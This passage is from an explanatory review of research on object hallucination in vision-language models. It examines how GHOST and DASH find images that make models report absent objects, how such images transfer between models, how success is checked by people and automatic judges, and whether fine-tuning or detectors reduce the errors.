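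Checking images with people takes more work than checking them with a detector. The 40 voters gave about 106 votes each, so getting three votes on every success for Qwen2.5-VL would take about 80 people with the same workload. That is possible for GHOST but unrealistic for the 950,000 images that DASH found, so people could check only a sample of those.

### A multimodal model as judge

A second multimodal model can check things that an object detector can't, such as whether a vase is transparent. Ghost-100's audit and SEAM's verifier both use one. In *NegT2IBench*, the multimodal judges that matched people's judgments about as well as the detector did needed 2.7 to 11.6 times as much memory. They took 0.49 to 3.29 seconds per image to answer an average of 4.66 questions. That is about 0.1 to 0.7 seconds per question, so a judge isn't necessarily slower than a detector when checking for one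 object.

A judge that agrees with people on most questions can still do poorly on some kinds. *GenOlympiad* (2026), another test of image generators, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge. On 365 questions about generated images, the automatic verdict matched the majority of three people 95.3% of the time. For 117 of these questions, the test normally requires the judge to ground its answer in evidence. When the researchers asked the judge those 117 directly, without that requirement, it agreed with people on only 80 (68.4%). Asking a judge only "Is there a knife?" also leaves out that requirement.

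A judge may also make the same error as the tested model. Most of the images GHOST made for Qwen2.5-VL also misled Gemini 2.5 Flash. If Gemini had been the judge, it would have reported the absent knife, and the researchers would have discarded a real hallucination. Such a check mainly keeps images that mislead the tested model but not the judge, so it misses the errors that models share.

When Augustin and colleagues collected images for training, they kept only those for which two multimodal models, Llama 3.2-VL and Qwen2-VL, both answered "No", which made it less likely that the object was there. For DASH-B, they instead kept images that misled both models, so the models' answers could not confirm that the object was absent, and people had to check every image.

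### Why better models need stricter checks

A check that works well when testing a weak model can fail when testing a strong one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images contain the target object. The detector rejects 90 of these and misses 10, and for simplicity it passes all 900 images without the object. The tested model correctly answers "Yes" for the 10 missed images, and the researchers count these answers as hallucinations.

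| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the 900 images without the object | 3% | 0.5% |
| Genuine hallucinations | 27 | 4.5 |
| Correct answers counted as hallucinations | 10 | 10 |
| Reported hallucinations | 37 | 14.5 |
| Share of reports that are false | 27% | 69% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but most of the better model's reported hallucinations are correct answers. These false reports also make the gap between the models look smaller than it is. The weaker model hallucinates six times as often but has only 2.6 times as many reported hallucinations. To keep the share of false reports at 27% for the better model, the detector would have to miss fewer than 2 of the 100 objects instead of 10.

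In POPE, for example, 35 of PaliGemma's 137 apparent errors were due to wrong labels. Those 35 labels affect only 0.8% of the questions about absent objects, but they account for more than a quarter of the apparent errors. *RePOPE* found that label errors were unevenly spread across the benchmark's subsets, and that correcting them noticeably changed the ranking of models.

The problem is probably worse in a search like GHOST's than on a fixed test set, because the search itself can add the object. GHOST also makes up to four images from each embedding, and each new image is another chance for the detector to miss a real knife.

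Better models also produce fewer images to check, only about 15 for the better model in the example. If each of three voters independently overlooked an object 8.8% of the time, as the GHOST controls suggest, their majority would overlook it only 2.2% of the time. About 0.2 of the 10 false reports would then remain, or 5% of the total. Real voters do worse than this because their errors aren't independent, since a knife that one person overlooks is probably hard for the others to see too.

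### When "Yes" is a reasonable answer

Better checks don't help if people disagree about what should count as the object. DASH's ambiguous images show why people might disagree. An aerial photograph may be too coarse to distinguish a barn from a house, and nobody can rule out a tiny sea snail in a photograph of a beach. The label can also be ambiguous even when the picture is clear. "Glasses" was meant for eyewear, but some of the images contained drinking glasses.

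Whether a picture taken inside a boat "contains a boat" is a matter of convention, so GHOST's picture of a boat's interior is ambiguous even if Qwen2.5-VL described the cabin accurately. In another example, the original photograph shows a cat on the floor beside some suitcases. Qwen2.5-VL reported a bus in the regenerated version, saying it could see seats and a patterned wall typical of one. DASH's labellers had a similar problem with pictures that could show the inside of a futuristic aeroplane or train, and marked them as ambiguous.

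The banana's stem is different because a person can recognise it as a stem and still see why it looks like a blade. Yazdan Parast and colleagues argue that such cues don't convince human observers, and on average the votes support this. If nearly everyone who looks at the banana says there is no knife, a model that answers "Yes" is hallucinating, even if the error is understandable.

But it is hard to judge the borderline images from an average over 500, because a few pictures on which voters split evenly would hardly change a total of 86% "No". A narrow majority also doesn't make the other answer unreasonable. If four in ten people see a boat, it makes little sense to call the model's "Yes" a hallucination. The vote is convincing for pictures on which nearly everyone agrees, and the rest belong in a separate category.

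The model's explanation can help to sort these cases. A claim that there is a blade on the plate is false under any definition of "knife". A description of the cabin, however, could be accurate even if the labeller requires a visible hull. But a model that has already written "Yes" may produce details to fit that answer, so its explanation is limited evidence.

*DefaultShift* (2026), a study of how faster image generators change the default look of objects, handles uncertainty better. Three people judged each of 300 generated images and could answer "unclear". For colour, 87% of the images had a usable human label, and the automatic label was correct for 91.2% of these. Counting the images without a usable label as errors lowers the accuracy to 79.3%. The paper reports both figures, so readers can see how much the accuracy depends on the doubtful images.

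The same calculation works for DASH. Among the images with a clear label, the object was absent from 94.4% (87.0 / 92.2). If ambiguous images count against DASH, the figure is 87.0%. This calculation isn't possible for GHOST because its voters couldn't say they were unsure.

### What a sound report should state

Readers can judge a success rate only if the researchers report:

- the detector and its threshold, with the number of images it rejected for each object
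- whether interiors, parts, toys and drawings count as the object, decided before the search begins
- how many people judged each image in a random sample of successes, with separate totals for "present", "absent" and "unclear"
- how often the same people answered "Yes" on control images with the object and on controls without it
- the success rate before and after correcting for images that contain the object, both with the same denominator

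The sample also has to be large enough to support the claim. If people label 500 randomly chosen images and find the object in 13.7%, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. With 50 images of a single object, it is nearly ten points. A sample of GHOST's size is therefore large enough to correct the overall rate, but it can't reliably show whether bottles are present more often than clocks.

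## Why the images work, and whether they mislead other models

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why a model reports an object, such as a knife, in a picture that people agree doesn't contain one. The model may have learned that certain surroundings go with the object, its vision encoder may be unable to tell the object from something else, or its language model may supply the expected answer with little use of the image. More than one of these can be true, but they lead to different predictions about which other models an image should mislead.

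### Associations between objects and their surroundings

A spurious cue is something that often accompanies an object without being part of it, such as mountains for a ptarmigan. Yazdan Parast and colleagues cite *Seeing What's Not There* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that multimodal models rely too heavily on such cues and report the object when only the cue is present.

Many of the clusters that DASH found fit this explanation. PaliGemma reported a fireboat in pictures of police using water cannons, which fireboats also carry, and the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT reported shallots in pictures of kitchens. Other clusters don't fit. The Vicuna version reported strawberries in pictures of festive door wreaths, probably because of the red and green, and the Mistral version reported a gymnast's horizontal bar in pictures of water bottles. PaliGemma also reported a leopard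 in pictures of beads, and Augustin and colleagues suggest a link through language. Some beads have a leopard pattern and are called "leopard beads", although the ones in the cluster were of another kind.

Developers train their models on similar images and captions from the web, so different models should learn many of the same associations. If these associations are the main cause of the hallucinations, an image that misleads one model should mislead most others, whatever their encoder or language model. Triggers that anyone could guess should also transfer better than triggers optimised for one model.

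### Blind spots of the vision encoder

VHTest started from pairs of photographs that are examples of blind spots, because CLIP gives the two photographs in each pair nearly the same vector although they look different. Yazdan Parast and colleagues cite *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) for this explanation. That paper attributes models' trouble with basic visual questions to encoders based on CLIP.

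That study is now partly out of date, because several developers have moved to other encoders. PaliGemma uses SigLIP, and Qwen2-VL has a custom encoder. A blind spot of CLIP can explain errors in these models only if their encoders share it. If this explanation is right, images should transfer best between models with the same encoder, as the perturbations in "Mirage in the Eyes" did.

### Expectations from language

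Some models answer questions about an image even when nobody has supplied one. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) call this "mirage" behaviour, a term from another 2026 paper, and look for signs of it when the model does have the image. They asked two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, the same questions with and without the image. If the two answers agreed and used similar words, they labelled the one given with the image as mirage-like. If the model said it couldn't answer when the image was missing, they labelled the answer it gave with the image as not mirage-like. They also had GPT-4o-mini rephrase every question four times, because a small change in wording sometimes switched a model from one behaviour to the other.

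They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal activations when it was given the image. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, the classifiers were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the text of the answers was right 62% of the time for Ovis and 59% for Qwen. The advantage of using activations was much smaller on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, where the scores for Qwen were 58% with activations and 55% with text.

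Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that two different causes produce these answers. Sometimes the wording of the question gives the answer away, and the model ignores the image. At other times the model behaves as if it had seen an image that doesn't exist. To measure how much the question alone helps, they compare two probabilities, both without an image:

index = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

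For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, so the question made the correct answer about a third less likely. Yet models often gave mirage-like answers to VQA-RAD questions too, and GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the questions behind those answers couldn't be answered without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize from this that the models imagined images. The mirage-like label is also uncertain, since a model can give the same answer twice by guessing correctly the first time and looking at the image the second time.

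Language alone can't explain GHOST's results, because changing the image changed the answer. Language could still contribute if a vague cue in the image is enough to trigger an expected answer. In that case, multimodal models that share a language model should make errors on the same images, even if their image encoders differ.

### GHOST's images on other models

Yazdan Parast and colleagues showed GHOST's successful images to the other two tested models and to four more. Of those four, Aya Vision (32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (11 billion) are open, and the other two are commercial. The table shows the transfer rates.

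| Receiving model | Images made for Qwen2.5-VL | Images made for LLaVA-v1.6 | Images made for GLM-4.1V-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | | 52.6% | 63.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 62.2% | | 57.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 72.0% | 50.5% | |
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 50.5% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6% | 42.8% | 53.8% |
| Aya Vision | 71.1% | 54.4% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 65.8% | 49.7% | 69.1% |

Transfer depends more on which model the images were made for than on which model receives them. On the last four models, images made for Qwen2.5-VL had an average transfer rate of 65.5%, compared with 63.6% for those made for GLM-4.1V-Thinking and 49.4% for those made for LLaVA-v1.6. It is unclear whether LLaVA's images transfer less because LLaVA is easier to mislead, so that weaker cues are enough. LLaVA answered "Yes" to 12% of the starting photographs, twice Qwen's share, but GLM answered "Yes"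 to 11% and its images transferred well. GLM's images are an imperfect comparison, though, because they were made with weaker penalties, which may have allowed stronger cues.

The table gives little evidence that CLIP's blind spots are the main cause. GHOST searches among CLIP embeddings, and LLaVA-v1.6 uses CLIP as its encoder, yet LLaVA was among the receiving models the images misled least often.

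### What the receiving models would have answered anyway

Yazdan Parast and colleagues conclude that different models share failure patterns. But a transfer rate of 66.5% shows only that GPT-4o answered "Yes" to two thirds of the images. It may also have answered "Yes" to some of the original photographs, or to versions that unCLIP regenerated without any misleading cue. The paper doesn't report either rate for any receiving model.

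For two of the models, the main experiment gives an upper limit on the share of originals that already drew a "Yes". LLaVA-v1.6 answered "Yes" to 1,214 of the 10,000 starting photographs. Even if all of these were among the 2,816 photographs that led to a success with Qwen2.5-VL, they would make up 43% of that group. At least 19 of LLaVA's 62.2 percentage points must therefore come from photographs for which it had originally answered "No". For GLM, the limit is 39%, which leaves at least 32 of its 72.0 points. The true overlap is probably much smaller, so most of the "Yes" answers are likely to be new. This calculation isn't possible for GPT-4o or Gemini.

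A general tendency to answer "Yes" may still play a part. GLM had answered "Yes" to 29% of the starting photographs for bottles and 24% of those for buses, its two highest rates. Qwen's images also misled it most often for these two objects, at 85.4% each. For knives, its starting rate was 3% and Qwen's images misled it 52.7% of the time. LLaVA shows no such pattern. Its starting rate for buses was its second highest, but Qwen's bus images misled it only 49.6% of the time, which is below its average.

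As in GHOST's main experiment, the more serious gap is the lack of results for plain regenerations of the same photographs. If GPT-4o answered "Yes" to 30% of them, for example, GHOST's cues would account for only 36.5 of the 66.5 points. Another control could use the roughly 25,500 images that GHOST already generated while trying to mislead Qwen2.5-VL, which passed the detector but didn't make Qwen answer "Yes". If GPT-4o answered "Yes" to these nearly as often as to the images that misled Qwen, its errors would have little to do with what misled Qwen. A much lower rate would be good evidence that the two models share a weakness.

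### Could the object be in the images?

Images that do contain the object also raise the transfer rate, because a good receiving model will correctly answer "Yes". In the human study, 13.7% of the votes on Qwen's images were "Yes". Suppose that share of the images contained the object and GPT-4o recognised it every time. Its error rate on the remaining images would be

(66.5 − 13.7) / (100 − 13.7) = 61.2%

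The same correction lowers Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 58.6% to 52.0% and LLaVA's from 62.2% to 56.2%, so mislabelled images can explain only a small part of the transfer.

Borderline images are harder to rule out. If a regenerated kitchen looks like a boat's cabin, several models may answer "Yes" for the same good reason. Agreement between models would then reflect the picture more than a weakness they share. Yazdan Parast and colleagues could test this with the votes they already have by checking whether the images that misled the most models also got the most "Yes" votes from people.

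### DASH's photographs on other models

DASH avoids the problem of regeneration because its images existed before the search. Augustin and colleagues tested three models and showed the images found for each one to the other two. They also mention showing them to seven further models, but report results for only six. The seventh may be a model with a DINOv2 encoder that they list without a result.

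The table gives each receiving model's average transfer rate and its recall on photographs that do contain the object. The Prismatic family includes models with different encoders but the same language model.

| Receiving model | Vision encoder | Language model | Average transfer rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | SigLIP | Gemma | 35% | 81% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CLIP | Vicuna | 56% | 87% |
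| LLaVA-NeXT | CLIP | Mistral | 31% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CLIP | Llama 3 | 31% | 81% |
| Prismatic | CLIP | Vicuna | 60% | 83% |
| Prismatic | SigLIP | Vicuna | 43% | 77% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | custom | Qwen2-7B | 19% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | custom | Qwen2-72B | 18% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2-Vision | custom | Llama 3.1 | 11% | 80% |

Changing only the language model or only the encoder made a large difference to the transfer rate. A general tendency to answer "Yes" explains part of this difference, since the version with the higher transfer rate usually also had the higher recall. It can't explain all of it, because both Qwen2-VL models have high recall but make few errors. Using a language model ten times as large hardly reduced the errors.

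These rates also lack a baseline, because Augustin and colleagues don't report how often the receiving models answer "Yes" to ordinary photographs without these 380 objects. PaliGemma's rate of 3% on POPE is only a rough guide to that baseline.

Labelling errors affect the lowest rates most. Llama 3.2-Vision answered "Yes" to 10% of the photographs that DASH-OPT had found for PaliGemma. In the sample that people checked, about 5% of these photographs contained the object. With a recall of 80%, Llama would have correctly reported it in about 4% of all the photographs, so roughly 40% of its apparent errors could be correct answers. Another 8% of the sample was ambiguous, which could account for the rest. The CLIP version of Prismatic answered "Yes" to 49%, and photographs containing the object explain at most about a tenth of those answers.

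### Which explanation fits the transfer results?

DASH allows a direct test of the encoder explanation, because PaliGemma and one of the Prismatic models use the same type of SigLIP encoder. The photographs DASH-OPT found for PaliGemma misled the SigLIP version of Prismatic 34% of the time and the CLIP version 49% of the time, the opposite of what the encoder explanation predicts. On average, the CLIP version's rate was 15.5 percentage points higher than the SigLIP version's on photographs found for PaliGemma, and 18.5 points higher on those found for LLaVA-NeXT, which uses CLIP. Sharing an encoder therefore seems to add only about three points.

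The evidence that sharing a language model helps photographs mislead other models is mixed. If it does help, photographs found for the Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT should do especially well on Prismatic, which also uses Vicuna. With DASH-OPT, they misled the CLIP version of Prismatic 59% of the time, slightly less than the 63% for photographs found for the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT. But the gap was much wider on the Llama version of LLaVA-NeXT, at 27% against 41%. Sharing Vicuna may have helped on Prismatic, or Prismatic may answer "Yes" so readily that differences between the photographs matter less.

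If the images work because of learned associations, guessable triggers should transfer better than optimised ones. On the six models that DASH didn't target, photographs found with Llama's text queries had an average transfer rate of 32%, compared with 29% for those found with optimised queries. Associations that many models share therefore fit DASH's results best, though the pattern is weak and many errors didn't transfer at all.

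GHOST and DASH both tested images made for the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT on the same Llama 3.2 model. GHOST's images misled it 50% of the time, and DASH's 14% to 15%. Mislabelled images are too rare in either set to explain a gap of 35 points. GHOST may produce stronger cues, since it can build a resemblance into the picture and uses a looser detector threshold. Llama may also make more errors on regenerated pictures in general, and the two projects used different objects and questions. Without a baseline on plain regenerations, it isn't clear how much of GHOST's 50% rate reflects a weakness that also affects Llama on ordinary photographs.

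### Which design choices reduce hallucination

The receiving models in both experiments are from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the transfer rates may not apply to current models.

In *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models on a different set of altered images. They edited COCO photographs with the image generator FLUX and kept 502 edited images that passed a human check. Each yes/no question has opposite correct answers for the original and edited images. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so one that gives the same answer for both scores zero. In "co-occurrence" pairs, the edit involves an object that usually goes with the scene. In "similarity" pairs, small random changes test whether the model confuses things that look alike.

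GLM-4.5 answered 85% of all pairs correctly, Qwen3-VL 78%, GPT-5 73%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 60%. When GPT-5 failed, it nearly always gave the same answer to both images, and it answered "Yes" to both in about 18% of all pairs. This pattern is consistent with a model that follows its expectations about the scene, but also with one whose encoder misses the edit.

To find out which design choices matter, He and colleagues compared versions of older open models. The table shows the share of pairs the models answered correctly before and after each change.

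| Change | Model | Co-occurrence pairs | Similarity pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger language model | LLaVA-1.6 | 61.0% → 62.4% | 71.8% → 71.8% |
| | BLIP2 | 30.9% → 32.3% | 43.3% → 31.0% |
| | InstructBLIP | 9.2% → 24.0% | 27.5% → 39.1% |
| Mistral instead of Vicuna | LLaVA-1.6 | 61.0% → 62.6% | 71.8% → 72.2% |
| Encoder with higher resolution | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.7% → 34.9% | 44.6% → 47.7% |
| Full training instead of LoRA, which trains few weights | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.2% → 28.9% | 34.2% → 35.6% |
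| Higher resolution and better training data | LLaVA-1.5-7B to LLaVA-1.6-7B | 34.9% → 61.0% | 47.7% → 71.8% |

He and colleagues conclude that a larger language model has limited benefits, that better encoders mainly reduce confusion between similar objects, and that improving the encoder and the training together helps most. Several of the differences they measured are too small to support a conclusion. The percentages imply 338 co-occurrence pairs and 174 similarity pairs, so the gain from a larger language model in LLaVA-1.6 is five pairs, and the gain on similarity pairs from higher resolution is also about five. They also contradict themselves about what reduces co-occurrence errors, crediting better language models in the abstract and better alignment between image and text in the conclusion.

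The effect of size is especially inconsistent. Increasing it improved InstructBLIP greatly but made BLIP2 worse on similarity pairs, and the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 scored lower than the 7-billion one on both types of pair. Together with DASH's results for Qwen2-VL, this suggests that developers can't rely on a larger language model to fix these errors. The largest improvement, from LLaVA-1.5 to LLaVA-1.6, came from changing both the resolution and the training data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

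## Training on the images to reduce hallucination

Developers can add images that mislead a model to its training data, along with the correct answers. Researchers tried this from the start. In 2024, Huang and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned (trained further) on VHTest hallucinated less and did no worse on other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues reported much the same for HaloQuest's training entries, but their result is hard to interpret because a model could improve its score just by rejecting more questions, without perceiving images any more accurately.

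### The basic recipe

GHOST's search changes an image to raise the probability of a wrong "Yes". Fine-tuning keeps the image and changes the model's weights to lower

loss = −log p(correct answer | question, image)

For the banana whose stem resembles a blade, the correct answer is "No". If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.8 lowers the loss to 0.22.

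If the training data contained only misleading images, every correct answer would be "No", and the model could minimise the loss by ignoring the image. GHOST and DASH therefore both add images that do contain the target object, with "Yes" as the correct answer. If all the "No" images are synthetic and all the "Yes" images are real photographs, the model may also learn to answer "No" to anything that looks synthetic. GHOST avoids this by generating the "Yes" images with unCLIP too. DASH doesn't have this problem because it takes both kinds of image from existing collections.

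Even if one generator makes both kinds of image, they may still differ subtly. GHOST's misleading images come from optimised embeddings and the "Yes" images don't, so the model might learn to recognise traces of the optimisation. Adding "No" images regenerated from the unchanged embeddings of photographs without the object would make this shortcut less useful.

Both groups trained with LoRA, which leaves a layer's original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it:

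new W = W + s · B · A

Here s is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are two narrow matrices whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. For a matrix of 4,000 × 4,000 weights, a correction of rank 2 has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million. GHOST's final configuration used rank 2, and DASH's used rank 8.

### GHOST's test on Qwen2.5-VL

Yazdan Parast and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 3,000 images in what they call a "small toy setup". For each of the ten objects, they used 150 GHOST images and 150 images they generated from photographs of the object.

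| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| POPE score (higher is better) | 88.7 | 93.2 |
| CHAIR per caption (lower is better) | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| CHAIR per mention (lower is better) | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| VQAv2, general questions about images (higher is better) | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| Similarity to human captions (higher is better) | 72.8 | 71.5 |

Yazdan Parast and colleagues trained several configurations, picked the one with the best POPE score, and reported its score on POPE's random setting, the easiest of its three. Luck in the selection probably explains only a small part of the apparently large gain. With 3,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 93% is about half a point, so picking the best of ten equally good configurations would add roughly 0.7 points. The bigger concern is that they tuned the training to POPE, using almost exactly its question, "Is there a … in the image?",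 and images based on COCO photographs, which POPE also uses.

The POPE gain may come mainly from recognising more objects that are present, rather than from hallucinating less. Suppose the scores are accuracies and Qwen2.5-VL had a true negative rate of 96%, similar to that of the newer models that Augustin and colleagues measured on POPE. Its recall would then have been 2 × 88.7 − 96 = 81.4%. Correcting every false positive would have raised its accuracy to only 90.7%, so at least 2.5 of the 4.5 points would have to come from higher recall. The result is almost the same if the scores are F1. Reporting recall and the true negative rate separately would show how much each improved.

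CHAIR measures hallucination in captions more directly, but the improvement is small. Out of 1,000 captions, the number with an invented object fell from 38 to 29. If the two sets of captions were independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. The paper doesn't give a paired comparison, which could be more conclusive because both sets describe the same photographs. It also doesn't report caption length, and shorter captions could have lowered the score.

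Some of the training labels are probably wrong. In the human study, 13.7% of votes were "Yes", meaning the voter saw the object in the image. If the same share of the 1,500 misleading images contained the object, about 200 examples would have trained the model to report a visible object as absent.

Two further comparisons would make the result more informative. Training covered ten of POPE's 80 objects, so separate scores for the other 70 would show whether the model learned anything general. A second model could be trained on the same number of ordinary images, with the same questions. If its POPE score also rose to about 93, the misleading images would have added nothing beyond what ordinary images provide.

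### DASH's test on PaliGemma

Augustin and colleagues ran a larger experiment, though they too call it a small proof of concept. For each of 380 objects, they sampled 200 photographs where PaliGemma had reported the object although it was absent, and 400 that contained it, for up to 228,000 in total. They held out one cluster of misleading photographs per object for testing.

They trained two versions of the model. In the "web positives" version, all the photographs containing the objects came from ReLAION-5B. For the "mixed positives" version, they replaced some of these with training photographs from Objects365, where objects are often small.

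| Measure | Before | Web positives | Mixed positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out clusters, share answered "No" | 0.0% | 77.7% | 57.6% |
| DASH-B, true negative rate | 26.4% | not reported | 45.9% |
| DASH-B, recall | 86.4% | not reported | 90.0% |
| AMBER, accuracy on existence questions | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| R-Bench, another hallucination benchmark | 79.9% | 81.0% | 80.2% |
| POPE, accuracy | 87.2% | not reported | 86.4% |
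| Recall on ImageNet photographs | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| Recall on COCO photographs | 84.0% | 80.4% | 88.8% |
| Recall on Objects365 photographs | 69.0% | 56.6% | 73.0% |
| TextVQA, questions about text in images | 57.6% | 56.2% | 56.5% |
| VQAv2 | 83.1% | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| COCO caption score | 124.5 | 123.2 | 121.3 |
| Flickr30k caption score | 77.4 | 77.5 | 77.1 |

The web positives version made fewer false-positive errors but missed many more objects. Its recall on Objects365 fell by 12 points, probably because the retrieved photographs showed their objects prominently, so the model had little practice with small ones. Changing those photographs restored recall but lost 20 points on the held-out clusters. The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of "Yes" images, and a paper that reports only the drop in false positives could hide the fact that the model misses more objects.

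The mixed positives version has the more convincing result because both its true negative rate and its recall rose on DASH-B. The paper reports that accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, but its leaderboard lists PaliGemma at 62.0% before training. The two tables have the same true negative rate before training but different recall (86.4% and 97.7%), so the 19.5-point rise in the true negative rate is the more reliable figure. After training, the model still reported the object in 54.1% of the DASH-B images that didn't contain it.

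The held-out clusters contain new photographs, but they can involve the same mistakes as the training clusters. For example, PaliGemma reported a ptarmigan in several separate clusters of mountain landscapes, so one could be held out while the others remained in the training data. The starting score of 0% also exaggerates the improvement, because Augustin and colleagues selected these photographs for PaliGemma's "Yes" answers. For some of them, the probability of "Yes" must have been only slightly higher than that of "No", so almost any further training would change some answers. As with GHOST, comparison with a model trained on ordinary photographs would show how much of the gain comes from the misleading ones.

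Both groups trained on a single wording of the question. This is a known risk for PaliGemma, whose earlier training seems to have helped with only one form of the question. The gains on AMBER suggest that some of the benefit of the new training carried over to other wordings, but Augustin and colleagues didn't repeat their test of eleven wordings on the fine-tuned model.

### Errors in POPE's labels

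POPE's labels come from COCO. When they miss an object, a model that correctly reports it is marked wrong, and fine-tuning that teaches the model to say the object is absent raises its score.

Augustin and colleagues checked PaliGemma's 137 apparent false positives, and their counts allow a rough estimate of this effect. POPE has 9,000 questions, so a model that learned to answer "No" in all 137 cases would gain 1.5 points of accuracy. Only 0.8 points would come from the 71 clear errors. Another 0.4 would come from wrongly answering "No" about 35 objects that are in the images, and 0.3 from the 31 ambiguous images.

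An effect of this size can't explain GHOST's gain of 4.5 points, but it matters for smaller changes, such as the 0.8 points that PaliGemma lost on POPE after DASH's training. COCO also contains the opposite error, labels that name an object that isn't visible. A model that answers "Yes" more readily after training would gain points from those labels, and PaliGemma's false positives don't show how common such labels are.

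*RePOPE*, by Neuhaus and Hein, provides corrected labels that can be used to check such gains. Anyone who has stored a model's answers from before and after training can score both sets on these labels without running the model again. This would be especially useful for the GHOST experiment. If its score of 93.2 is an accuracy, about 200 of the 3,000 answers still count as errors, and wrong labels could account for a sizeable share of them.

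### Using a model's own errors to guide its answers

Induced errors can also be used to train a separate model that checks the multimodal model's text as the text is generated. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) induced errors by adding noise to the image and by prompting the model to speculate. Combining a clean or noisy image with an ordinary or speculative prompt gave four kinds of description.

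They split the descriptions into short phrases and gave each phrase to the same multimodal model together with the clean image. The model classified the phrase as correct or hallucinated, and its confidence determined how much the phrase counted in training. If the confidence was 90% that one phrase was correct and 80% that another was a hallucination, the pair got a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With confidences of 60% and 55%, the weight was 0.33.

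Zhang and colleagues trained a small checker based on CLIP on these pairs, so that it gives correct phrases a higher similarity to the image than hallucinated ones. The multimodal model stays unchanged. The checker scores each new phrase as the model writes a description. If the score is too low, the program tries a different first word, then lowers the probability of words that depend little on the image. The method concentrates on the start of each phrase because errors were most frequent there in 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5.

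On AMBER, the method halved LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture, from 7.8% to 3.9%. The descriptions also covered fewer of the objects that are in the picture, down from 51.0% to 48.2%. For LLaVA-NeXT, this coverage fell from 55.8% to 45.3%, which the paper describes as a slight reduction. Part of LLaVA-NeXT's improvement may therefore come from mentioning fewer objects.

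The method misses some errors because the model that made them also labels them. The model can identify a mistake caused by noise once it is given the clean image. But GHOST's images and DASH's photographs are already clear and still mislead it. Given the altered banana, Qwen2.5-VL would probably confirm that there is a knife, and the checker would be trained on a wrong label. Using labels from a source other than the tested model, as GHOST and DASH do, can catch these errors.

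### Do hallucination detectors notice the image?

Some detectors are designed to detect hallucinations from signals inside the multimodal model, such as its attention, without extra training. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these detectors on captions for 5,000 COCO photographs. They compared the detectors with a rule that doesn't use the image and rates an object as more likely to be invented the later it appears in the caption.

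The table shows AUROC averaged over six multimodal models. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated object higher than a real one, and guessing would give 50%. For the last column, Chen and colleagues moved objects closer to the start of LLaVA-1.5's captions by deleting the sentences before them, which lowered the detectors' scores. They then replaced the same sentences with uninformative text to separate the effect of position from that of the lost content.

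| Detector | What it uses | AUROC | Share of the drop due to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR | attention to the image | 81.3% | about 93% |
| PAS | attention to the earlier caption | 81.2% | about 98% |
| Position alone | number of tokens before the object | 79.7% | |
| GLSim | similarity to the image and the prompt | 79.5% | about 67% |
| Internal Confidence | how well the image tokens predict the object | 76.2% | none |
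| Contextual Lens | similarity to the image | 73.2% | about 20% |

The position rule did almost as well as the best detectors, and SVAR and PAS seem to work mostly by tracking position in the caption. When Chen and colleagues replaced the photograph with a blank grey image but kept the caption, these two detectors did about as well as before. When they prompted LLaVA-1.5 to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, hallucinations appeared earlier in the captions, and both detectors fell to near chance.

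The detectors that use internal signals clearly beat two simpler measures, based on the probabilities of the output words, when the model would have invented the object even without the image. For hallucinations that depended on the image, the simpler measures did about as well.

Chen and colleagues used no generated misleading images, but their results suggest that GHOST images would be a hard test for a detector. The errors GHOST causes depend on the image, because the same model answered "No" to the original. The answer is also a single "Yes" or "No" at the start of the output, so a detector can't use its position. A useful experiment would test whether a detector can tell a wrong "Yes" on successful GHOST images from a correct "No" on regenerated images that failed to mislead the model. It should also include correct "Yes" answers, or the detector could succeed just by reading the answer.

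A classifier that combined all seven detectors with position reached an AUROC of 89% for LLaVA-1.5, compared with 83% for position alone. The simpler measures contributed to this gain, although they were weak on their own.

### Reducing hallucination without new training

Other methods change only how the model computes its answer. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) introduces LIME, which estimates how much each input token contributes to the next word. Before the model writes that word, LIME makes adjustments that increase the contribution of the image tokens, with a penalty for moving too far from the original prediction. It discards the adjustments after each word.

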